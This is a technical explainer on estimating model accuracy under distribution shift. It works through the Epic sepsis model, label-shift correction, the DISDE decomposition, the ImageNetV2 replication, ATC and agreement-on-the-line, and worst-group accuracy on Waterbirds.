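With more outcomes, there is one equation for each possible prediction. Write C for the table of joint frequencies in the test, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of test cases with prediction i and true outcome j. Write μ for the list of prediction rates in deployment. The method solves

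C · w = μ

for w, which contains one importance weight per outcome. In the two-outcome example the equations are 0.40 · w₁ + 0.05 · w₂ = 0.149 and 0.10 · w₁ + 0.45 · w₂ = 0.851. The solution is a weight of 0.14 for sepsis cases and 1.86 for the rest. Applying these weights to the original test results gives an accuracy of 89.3%, the correct figure for the hospital.

The calculation requires label shift and overlap in the outcomes. The confusion matrix must also be invertible, meaning that different mixes of outcomes produce different prediction rates. With two outcomes, the matrix is not invertible if the model alerts equally often for patients with and without sepsis, because the alert rate would then be the same at any prevalence.

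A weak model can satisfy the last condition and still give a useless estimate. In the example, the formula divides by 0.70, so an error of 1 point in the alert rate becomes 1.4 points of prevalence. At Michigan in 2021, sensitivity and specificity added to only 1.16, so the same error would become more than 6 points. With 1,000 new patients, chance variation in the alert rate alone would give the prevalence estimate a standard error of about 7.6 points, which is larger than the prevalence.

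A failure of the label shift assumption is harder to notice. Suppose prevalence is still 7%, but the new hospital's other patients have more complicated illnesses and specificity falls to 85%. The alert rate rises to 19.6%, and the formula attributes the whole increase to more sepsis. It estimates prevalence at 13.6% and predictive value at 56%, when the true predictive value is 29%. The alert rate alone can't reveal the mistake, because any rate between 10% and 80% fits some prevalence. The full distribution of scores offers a partial check, because under label shift it must be a mixture of the two distributions the developers saw in the test, one for patients with sepsis and one for patients without.

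### Why the AUC fell

A change in prevalence alone can't explain the gap between Epic's AUC and the one at Michigan. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence interval for the Michigan AUC is only 0.62 to 0.64. Either the patients within the sepsis and non-sepsis groups differed, or clinicians treated and recorded them differently, or the two evaluations defined sepsis differently.

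In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the 2021 study's researchers, called Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he didn't think its analysis was wrong. He said that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened.

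In a later study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition of sepsis can matter. They scored 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system with a revised version of Epic's model, then compared the same scores with three definitions: Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use; SEP-1, which underlies hospital quality reporting; and the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event. They also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises predictive value across levels of sensitivity.

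| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | **0.24** |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | **0.94** | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The AUC varied by 0.09 across sepsis definitions, with the same patients and model. SEP-1 gave the highest AUC, but Sepsis-3 gave the highest precision–recall area, partly because it counts more than twice as many cases. These results are for the revised model, so they don't show how much of the original model's gap came from its definition of sepsis.

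The timing of the scores can matter even more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the original model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they used each patient's highest score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and to 0.47 when they also excluded scores recorded after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture or an order for antibiotics. The model used some treatments as inputs, so a high score could partly reflect what clinicians had already noticed.

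These AUCs estimate different quantities. A hospital that wants an alert to prompt earlier treatment needs to know how well the model works before clinicians act, and its AUC then is 0.47, no better than guessing. Earlier scores also use fewer test results, which may explain some of the drop. In 85% of sepsis cases at Michigan, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. A hospital where clinicians act later could get a different AUC even with identical patients.

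The mix of patients within each group also affects the AUC. Dutta and colleagues describe the AUC as independent of incidence, which is correct for pure label shift, but in their data it was lower where sepsis was more common. Among emergency patients in the most urgent triage category, 18.2% had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition and the AUC was 0.74. In the "less urgent" category, 0.1% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.95. Patients without sepsis in the most urgent category are often very ill too, which makes them hard to distinguish from those with sepsis. Prevalence and patient mix will often change together, because a hospital usually has more sepsis when its patients are sicker overall.

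The same pattern appeared across hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an average AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation in results to real differences between sites, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform at any one hospital.

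### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model (gradient-boosted decision trees), and each health system can retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the revised version at four US health systems, using 227,091 hospital visits and the Sepsis-3 definition. All four had first adjusted the model to local data. To make the results comparable, the study set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

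| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | **0.92** |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | **96%** |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | **26%** | 25% | 20% |

Oregon had the highest predictive value but also three times MetroHealth's rate of false alerts among patients without sepsis (12% against 4%). Its alerts were right more often because sepsis was more common there. At MetroHealth's prevalence of 1.8%, Oregon's sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of about 8%. Choosing between the two versions of the alert by predictive value alone would favour the one used where sepsis was more common.

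The revised model is clearly better than the original. On the same visits, it had a higher AUC at every site than the original, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Comparing the revised model's AUC of 0.82 at Michigan with the 0.63 from the 2021 study would be less reliable, because the two studies used different patients and definitions.

However, the 60% sensitivity excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if no count is available. These patients made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there to about 42%. The alerts were also live during the study and may have led clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. That could have inflated the measured accuracy, although sepsis rates stayed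 close to their earlier levels.

### Splitting a drop into its sources

When some deployment labels are available, evaluators can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from different inputs and how much from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for this called DISDE. It applies to average losses such as the error rate, so for a sepsis model it would split the change in error rate at a chosen threshold, not the change in AUC.

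The two populations can only be compared directly on inputs that occur in both. DISDE therefore constructs a shared population, S, that gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

s(x) is proportional to p(x) · q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x in the test, and R_Q(x) its average loss on the same input in deployment. The total change is then the sum of three parts:

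- mean of R_P under S, minus mean of R_P under P (a harder mix of familiar inputs)
- mean of R_Q − R_P under S (a changed relation)
- mean of R_Q under Q, minus mean of R_Q under S (inputs that are rare or absent in the test)

To estimate these weights, the evaluators train the same kind of classifier as for importance weights, but use its probabilities instead of its odds. With equal numbers of test and deployment inputs, they weight each test example by the probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment example by the probability that it came from the test, so no weight exceeds 1.

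Suppose a hospital has only two kinds of patient:

| | Share of test | Share of deployment | Share of S | Error rate in test | Error rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 80% | 40% | 64% | 10% | 10% |
| Complex cases | 20% | 60% | 36% | 30% | 40% |

The overall error rate doubles from 14 to 28%. Moving from the test mix to the shared mix adds 3.2 points, the changed relation adds 3.6, and moving from the shared mix to the deployment mix adds 7.2. Different inputs account for 10.4 of the 14 points. This split depends on where the changed relation is measured, and measuring it on the deployment mix would give it 6 points instead of 3.6. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other shared populations are possible, but found that the choice had little effect on their qualitative conclusions.

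One test of DISDE used US census data, with shifts whose causes were known. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia had 70% accuracy there but 61% in Maryland. Education had been deliberately withheld from the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia data alone raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

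Another test used a model trained only on people aged 25 or under. DISDE correctly attributed most of the model's errors in the general population to unfamiliar inputs, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely overrepresented young people, more of the drop in accuracy came from a change in the mix of familiar inputs. In that case, reweighting the existing training data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

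The education example also shows that the method can count a change in the mix of an unrecorded variable as a changed relation. For a sepsis alert, the part of the drop attributed to a changed relation could include unrecorded differences in patients, different clinical practice and a different definition of sepsis. Relabelling the same patients under both definitions, as Dutta and colleagues did, would isolate the effect of the definition.

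DISDE can also group patients by outcome instead of input. The changed-relation part then measures whether the model does better or worse within the sepsis and non-sepsis groups. Under pure label shift this part is zero, so the whole rise in accuracy from 85.0% to 89.3% in the earlier example would come from the change in prevalence.

A model's inputs can change even when the patients have not. For example, a laboratory might start reporting a result in different units, or a data feed might drop it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both population changes and data faults on older, labelled data to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, separating population changes from data faults generally made both estimates more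 accurate. A hospital could use the estimated improvement to decide whether to repair a data feed before spending money on new labels or retraining.

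## Accuracy without deployment labels: the ImageNet retest

Labels from deployment would let us measure a model's accuracy directly, but they can take weeks to arrive or cost too much to collect. Several methods instead predict accuracy from labelled test data and unlabelled deployment inputs. Researchers often test these methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, because it has a second test set on which models do much worse than on the first.

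### Rebuilding the test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the steps that had produced the original test set. They gathered new photographs from Flickr, which the ImageNet team had also searched, and kept to uploads from a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, selected the images that showed a given category from grids of 48. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. Images with a high selection frequency also tend to be easier for models to classify.

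The grids also contained images from the original test set, so the team could estimate the distribution of their selection frequencies. For each category, the team then sampled ten new images to match that distribution. The resulting 10,000 images make up ImageNetV2.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
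| NASNet-A-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average, but the ranking hardly changed. The new scores followed the old ones almost in a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

For ResNet-152 this gives 66.7%, close to the actual 67.0%. The original test was therefore a good guide to which model to choose, but it overstated how often that model would be right. A buyer who needed 75% accuracy and was choosing between ResNet-152 and VGG-19 would have picked the better model, ResNet-152, but would have accepted it even though it fell 8 points short on the new images.

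Chance can't explain the drop, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about 1 point. Each extra point on the original test came with 1.11 points on the new one, which is evidence against overfitting that grew as researchers tuned models on the same test images for almost a decade. The newest models had the most opportunity to benefit from that tuning, so their gains should have carried over least to the new images. Overfitting that inflated every model's score equally would still fit the pattern.

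Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. To see how easily a new test set can turn out harder, they drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, removed wrong labels by hand, and varied only how they used the selection frequencies.

| Rule for choosing images | Mean selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
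| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and models of similar accuracy.

### Why the scores might fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of the straight line, as an illustration and not a proven explanation. Every image has a difficulty, and difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every classifier has a skill, s, and is more likely to be right when its skill exceeds the difficulty. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

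accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, is called the probit. Taking the probit of both sides leaves a straight-line function of s. A second test set with its own μ and σ gives another straight-line function of the same s, so the two sets of probits lie on a line when plotted against each other.

This only works if the same images are difficult for all the classifiers. Models 1 and 2 in the three-slice example don't meet this condition because they are strong on different slices, so no single skill number describes either of them.

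### A flaw in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise in the workers' judgements made the new test set harder than its builders intended. They compare the problem to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two groups have identical records, but the fair coins will land heads only half the time in future.

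The unfiltered Flickr pool probably contained many more confusing images than the original test set, so a Flickr image with a high selection frequency from ten workers was more likely to owe it to luck than an original image with the same measured frequency. In the study's simplest model, with illustrative settings, 29% of the matched set is still distributed like the unfiltered pool when ten workers judge each image, and 9% when forty do. Real data showed the same tendency. Rebuilding the test set with judgements from only five workers per image widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

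The team then asked 40 workers about each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the 2019 measurements, the new images had scored slightly higher, at 73% against 71%. Weighting the new images to match the original frequencies, as in post-stratification, cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 judgements leave some noise, so the team also fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies, which reduced the gap to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01, so better models no longer had a clear advantage in robustness.

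The correction changes the estimand to accuracy on new images that are as easy to recognise as the original ones, which reduces the drop from 11.7 points to 3.6. The drop is still 11.7 points for someone whose photographs resemble ImageNetV2 as it was built. The remaining 3.6 points could reflect overfitting, a real shift or further selection effects. One possible selection effect is that the original images had satisfied both the first ImageNet workers and the later ones, while the new images had satisfied only the later ones.

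### Average thresholded confidence

Selection frequencies need human judgements, which an evaluator with only unlabelled deployment data doesn't have. The model's own confidence is free. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use it in a method called average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

1. Run the model on labelled test data, and record its error rate and its confidence in each answer.
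2. Find the threshold at which the share of test examples with lower confidence equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on unlabelled deployment inputs. The share with confidence below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 test examples right, with confidences of 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83, 0.88, 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. The error rate is 20%, so two examples must fall below the threshold, and a threshold of 0.65 works. Ten deployment inputs have confidences of 0.45, 0.50, 0.58, 0.63, 0.72, 0.80, 0.86, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. Four are below 0.65, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

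The number of test examples below the threshold has to match the number the model got wrong, two in this case, but they don't have to be the same examples. ATC also doesn't need a confidence of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being right, whereas averaging the deployment confidences does. That average is 0.74 here, which would suggest a much smaller drop in accuracy.

ATC assumes that the number of deployment examples below the threshold set on the test still matches the number of errors. If the model becomes overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, too few of them will fall below 0.65 and the accuracy estimate will be too high. In experiments on image and text datasets, Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times more accurate than earlier methods.

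### Agreement-on-the-line

An evaluator with several models can also use how often they give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues showed that the straight-line relation between test accuracy and accuracy on shifted data, which they called accuracy-on-the-line, occurs on many benchmarks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows nearly the same line.

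The evaluator measures each pair's agreement on the test data and on the unlabelled deployment data, and fits

Φ⁻¹(deployment agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(test agreement) + b

The same slope and intercept then convert each model's test accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(deployment accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) + b

With ImageNetV2 as the deployment data, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A model with 80% accuracy on the original test has a probit of 0.842. The agreement line maps this to 0.544, or 70.7% accuracy. The line fitted to the actual accuracies, which requires labels, gives 68.7%. The agreement line therefore predicts about 9 points of the 11-point drop.

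A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the deployment agreements of the particular model in question. For any two models, combining the equations above gives

mean probit of deployment accuracy = Φ⁻¹(deployment agreement) + a · [mean probit of test accuracy − Φ⁻¹(test agreement)]

Each pair of models gives one such equation, so three or more models give enough equations to solve for each model's accuracy by least squares. The models can be saved copies from different stages of one training run, though on ImageNetV2 this raised the average error from 2.1 to 3.6 points.

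### How large the errors were

Baek and colleagues compared ALine-D with ATC on several shifts. R² measures how well a straight line fits the accuracies, where 1 is a perfect fit. The errors are absolute, averaged, and given in percentage points.

| Shift | R² of accuracy line | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (small images, rebuilt test set) | 0.999 | **1.11** | 1.21 |
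| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 (another rebuilt test set) | 0.999 | **3.93** | 4.35 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 2.06 | **1.14** |
| fMoW (satellite images, other times and places) | 0.998 | **1.30** | 1.53 |
| Camelyon17 (cancer tissue, other laboratories) | 0.263 | **5.47** | 11.93 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras, other locations) | 0.738 | **4.95** | 12.12 |

When the line fits, both methods are usually accurate enough to be useful. ATC tended to do badly on weak models, while ALine-D did about equally well on weak and strong ones. Labelling about 300 random deployment images would also be expected to give an average error of 2 points when accuracy is near 70%. An evaluator who can get 300 labels should probably do so, since a random sample needs no assumption about the shift.

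The linear relationship fails on Camelyon17, where models with the same test accuracy differed widely in accuracy on tissue from other laboratories, so picking the model with the best test score would have been unreliable. The agreement line fitted just as badly, with an R² of 0.226, so an evaluator could have noticed the problem without deployment labels.

This check can also give false reassurance, because a tight line shows that agreement changes in a regular way but doesn't guarantee that accuracy changes in the same way. On CIFAR-10.2 both lines fitted almost perfectly, but the slope was 0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement. ALine-D was off by nearly 4 points, and the evaluator couldn't have detected this from the unlabelled data.

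### Fine-tuned foundation models

The models in these tests mostly came from separate training runs. Developers now often fine-tune a large pretrained model briefly, and versions fine-tuned from the same model can make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways to make the versions differ: changing the random starting values of the final layer, the order of the training data, or the subset of the data used.

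Only varying the random starting values reliably gave accurate estimates. For versions of CLIP, an image model, tested on distorted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy with random starting values and 36 to 37% with the other two methods. Versions that differed only in their training data agreed almost as often on the distorted images as on ordinary ones, so their agreement line underestimated the drop in accuracy.

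Language models fine-tuned on MNLI were tested on SNLI, the reverse of the shift in the Mandoline tests. With suitably varied versions of the models, ALine-D had an average error of 2.9%, compared with 6.3% for ATC. On ImageNetV2, ATC was again better, with an error of 3.0% compared with 8.4% for ALine-D. The comparison left out shifts where the agreement line fitted poorly.

Language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 families all fell on the same accuracy line despite being trained on different text. Image models with different pretraining data can fall on different lines, so a line from one family may give wrong estimates for another. The method was unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning, and the study didn't test long answers. Its largest language models had 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for the chatbots of 2026,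 which people mostly prompt without further training.

### Same inputs, different accuracy

Better algorithms can't remove the need for an assumption. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, unlabelled deployment data determine its accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift also determine q(y | x), the chance of each outcome given the input. Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but the earlier flu example, in which 80% of flu patients and 20% of other patients cough, also illustrates this. A simple classifier predicts flu for everyone who coughs.

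Suppose half the patients at each of two clinics have a cough. One clinic is seeing patients during a flu outbreak, which is a label shift. The other is a chest clinic whose patients are referred there because they cough, which is a covariate shift.

| | Test | Outbreak clinic | Chest clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 26% | 50% | 50% |
| Patients with flu | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Coughing patients with flu | 31% | 80% | 31% |
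| Classifier's accuracy | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The unlabelled data from the two clinics are identical, and so are the classifier's predictions and confidences. Any method that uses only these data must give both clinics the same estimate, which will be off by at least 8 points for one of them. Comparing several models doesn't help, because they would agree with each other equally often at both clinics.

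ATC and agreement-on-the-line therefore depend on regularities that held for many shifts between image or text datasets. Knowing the cause of a shift can justify a more specific assumption. For example, a doctor who knows that the chest clinic takes referrals for coughs can reweight the test results and get 64%.

### When the population and the records both change

Sometimes the cause is in the software that prepares the inputs. Leest and colleagues, whose counterfactual model testing separates population changes from data faults, give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the recorded amount of listening falls, subscribers may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a failed database join may have replaced some activity counts with zeros while people listen as much as before.

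The team simulated each cause, and then both together, on real subscription data. They estimated the model's current F1 in three ways. The simplest was to assume it hadn't changed. The second, importance weighting, treats the fall in listening as a change in the population. The third, optimal transport, treats it as a change in the records, by pairing new records with old ones and carrying over the old outcomes. The table gives each method's average error in F1 points.

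| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 12 | **1** | 41 |
| The join failed | 9 | 16 | **5** |
| Both | **6** | 11 | 36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right and did worse than no adjustment when that assumption was wrong. In the old data, subscribers with zero activity were usually about to leave. After a failed join, many subscribers whose activity is recorded as zero are active, so giving more weight to the old zeros overestimates how many will leave. When both changes occurred, neither method improved on the old score.

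Counterfactual model testing avoids this problem by using information from outside the model's inputs. Many data systems log whether a join succeeded or when a value was last updated. If the logs show that age is missing from 60% of current records, the evaluator removes age from 60% of the old labelled records and fills the gaps as the live system does. The evaluator then reweights the old records to match the current population on variables that the fault didn't affect, such as country and activity, and scores the model's predictions against the old labels.

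With simulated missing data in twelve public datasets, the combined method had an average F1 error of 2.6 points, compared with 4.8 for assuming no change and 4.0 for importance weighting alone. For the streaming service, its error was 6.8 points, compared with 11.2 for assuming no change and 9.9 for importance weighting alone. But on loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change was more accurate, with an F1 error of 2.9 points compared with 3.4 for the combined method. In these tests, the evaluator knew exactly which faults had occurred. The estimates were less accurate when four faults occurred together and the evaluator knew about only some of them.

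A twelve-week simulation of the streaming service shows what a monitoring team could gain. In week 6, the failed join affected many records, but repairing it would have barely improved F1. Correcting a faulty list of payment types would have helped most. In week 8, the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled and F1 dropped sharply, even without the simulated faults. The method missed this drop, and its cause remains unknown. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so a real service relying on these estimates could have gone more than a month without noticing the drop.

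## The worst known group: the Waterbirds benchmark

When nobody knows the deployment mix, evaluators can report accuracy on the worst group, as in the three-slice example. Researchers often study this statistic on Waterbirds, a set of edited bird photographs. A model can average 97% accuracy on Waterbirds while getting 40% of one group wrong.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or as a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a model can do well by relying mostly on the background. The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups.

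| Group | Training images | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The team trained an image network in the usual way, by minimising average loss, until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on its worst group.

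Sagawa and colleagues calculated the 97.3% by averaging the accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the training data. They didn't use a plain mean over the test images because the test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to score. With the training weights, getting every waterbird on land wrong would lower the average by only 1.2 points. With equal weights, a model with 60% accuracy on one of the four groups could not average more than 90%.

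The team also tested group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise its loss on the worst group instead of its average loss. The table compares the two objectives under three training regimes.

| Training regime | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until every training image is right | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
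| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Among the ordinary models, average accuracy varied by less than 4 points, while worst-group accuracy varied by more than 50. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also appears in datasets without edited photographs. An ordinary model that recognised blond hair in CelebA's celebrity photographs had an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset called MNLI in the Mandoline tests, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%.

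### Why the worst mix is a single group

Suppose deployment is some mixture of the named groups. Write L_g for the model's mean loss in group g, and q_g for that group's share of deployment. The shares add up to 1, so

L(Q) = Σ q_g · L_g ≤ Σ q_g · (largest L_g) = largest L_g

The inequality holds because replacing every group's loss with the largest one cannot lower the total. A deployment made up entirely of the worst group reaches the bound, so the worst mean loss over all mixtures is the loss of the worst single group. Apart from sampling error, the 97.3% model is therefore right at least 60% of the time on any mixture of the four groups.

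That guarantee can be very pessimistic, because few deployments consist only of waterbirds on land. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) relates the effect of a changed mix to how far the groups' shares move, whether they move towards harder groups, and how much losses differ between groups. If at most 10% of the mix moves between groups, accuracy can fall by at most 10% of the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups. For the Waterbirds model, the drop is at most 4 points, so accuracy would stay above 93%. Evaluators who can rule out larger changes should report this figure alongside the 60%.

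The likely mix of groups in deployment also matters for choosing between models. After more tuning, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary model had 97.0% average and 63.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 93.5% and 91.4% for group DRO. Suppose waterbirds on land are the worst group for both models and the other groups keep their relative shares. The ordinary model is then more accurate overall if waterbirds on land make up less than about 12% of deployment, which is ten times their share of the training data.

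### What the bound assumes

The named groups have to separate the cases the model handles differently. Suppose a model correctly classifies 98% of waterbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. An evaluator who grouped the images only by bird, using the training set's mix of backgrounds, would report 96% accuracy for waterbirds, which would mislead someone who photographs ducks in fields.

Group DRO can still help when the groups are imperfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with lipstick-wearing and added four other attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. The resulting model was 78.9% accurate on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% for a model trained with the original groups and 37.8% for an ordinary model. But the team still needed the original groups to measure this accuracy.

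The 60% bound also holds only if deployment is a mixture of the four Waterbirds groups. It doesn't cover a gull on a city roof, for example, which belongs to none of them.

Finally, the model's accuracy within each group has to stay the same. If the waterbirds on land were mostly gulls in the test but are mostly ducks in deployment, accuracy could fall below 60% without any change in the groups' shares. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, created shifts within minority groups, in some cases just by dividing the images differently between training and test. Existing robust training methods consistently failed under these shifts.

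Jo and colleagues' method guards against changes in the groups' shares and limited changes within each group. The change it allows within a group is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the group's number of training images, so it allows about eight times as much change for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. The analyst still has to choose the overall amount of change, and a shift larger than that could break the guarantee.

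### A minimum of noisy scores

The lowest observed score is usually too low. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy in each of ten groups, and the test has 50 examples from each. Each observed accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points. Some groups will score below 80% by chance, and the evaluator reports the unluckiest one. The lowest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors below their mean, so the expected minimum is

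80 − 1.54 × 5.7 ≈ 71%

The exact binomial calculation also gives 71% for ten groups, compared with 74% for four and 65% for a hundred. A buyer who requires a measured accuracy of at least 70% in every group would reject the ten-group model in about 27% of tests, even though its true accuracy is 80% in every group.

If each group's score is unbiased, the lowest observed score is, on average, no higher than the true accuracy of the worst group. This is because the lowest observed score can't exceed the observed score of the truly worst group, which is correct on average. The downward bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of examples in each, so evaluators who check more groups will tend to report worse results for the same model.

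In *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues describe this problem for image datasets that each combine 20 subjects with 20 artistic styles to make 400 groups. Their formula approximates the expected minimum for large numbers of groups. With ten groups it would give 68% in the example above, which exaggerates the bias.

Noise also inflates measured differences between groups. In the ten-group example, the best group would score about 88% on average, so the evaluator should expect a 17-point gap between the highest and lowest scores even though the groups are identical. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common measures of group differences are biased upwards in this way, especially when groups are small.

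This kind of bias explains little of the gap on Waterbirds. The ordinary model's score of 63.7% had a standard error of only 1.9 points, far smaller than the difference between that score and the average.

### Remedies for small groups

An evaluator who only wants to show that accuracy exceeds 70% in every group can compute a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for each group and require all of them to exceed 70%. This needs no correction for the number of groups. If some group's true accuracy is below 70%, the evaluator can make a false claim only if that group's bound exceeds its true accuracy, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, with 50 examples per group, the model in the example would have to score about 80% or more in all ten groups to pass, which would happen in fewer than 1% of tests.

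Identifying the worst group, or showing that some group's accuracy is below 70%, requires simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that they are likely to all contain the true accuracies. A simple version divides the 5% error rate among the ten groups. For a group with 35 correct answers out of 50, this widens the interval from 57–83% to 52–88%. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead finds simultaneous bounds by repeatedly resampling the test data. Rescaling these bounds makes them useful for a wider range of group sizes but looser for the largest groups.

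Pooling borrows information from other groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives an example from diabetes data in which almost half of the groups formed by combining attributes had fewer than 25 examples. A basic pooled estimate is

λ · (group's score) + (1 − λ) · (overall score)

where λ is the variance of the groups' true accuracies divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance. If the two variances are equal, λ is one half, and a group that scored 70% when the overall score was 80% gets an estimate of 75%.

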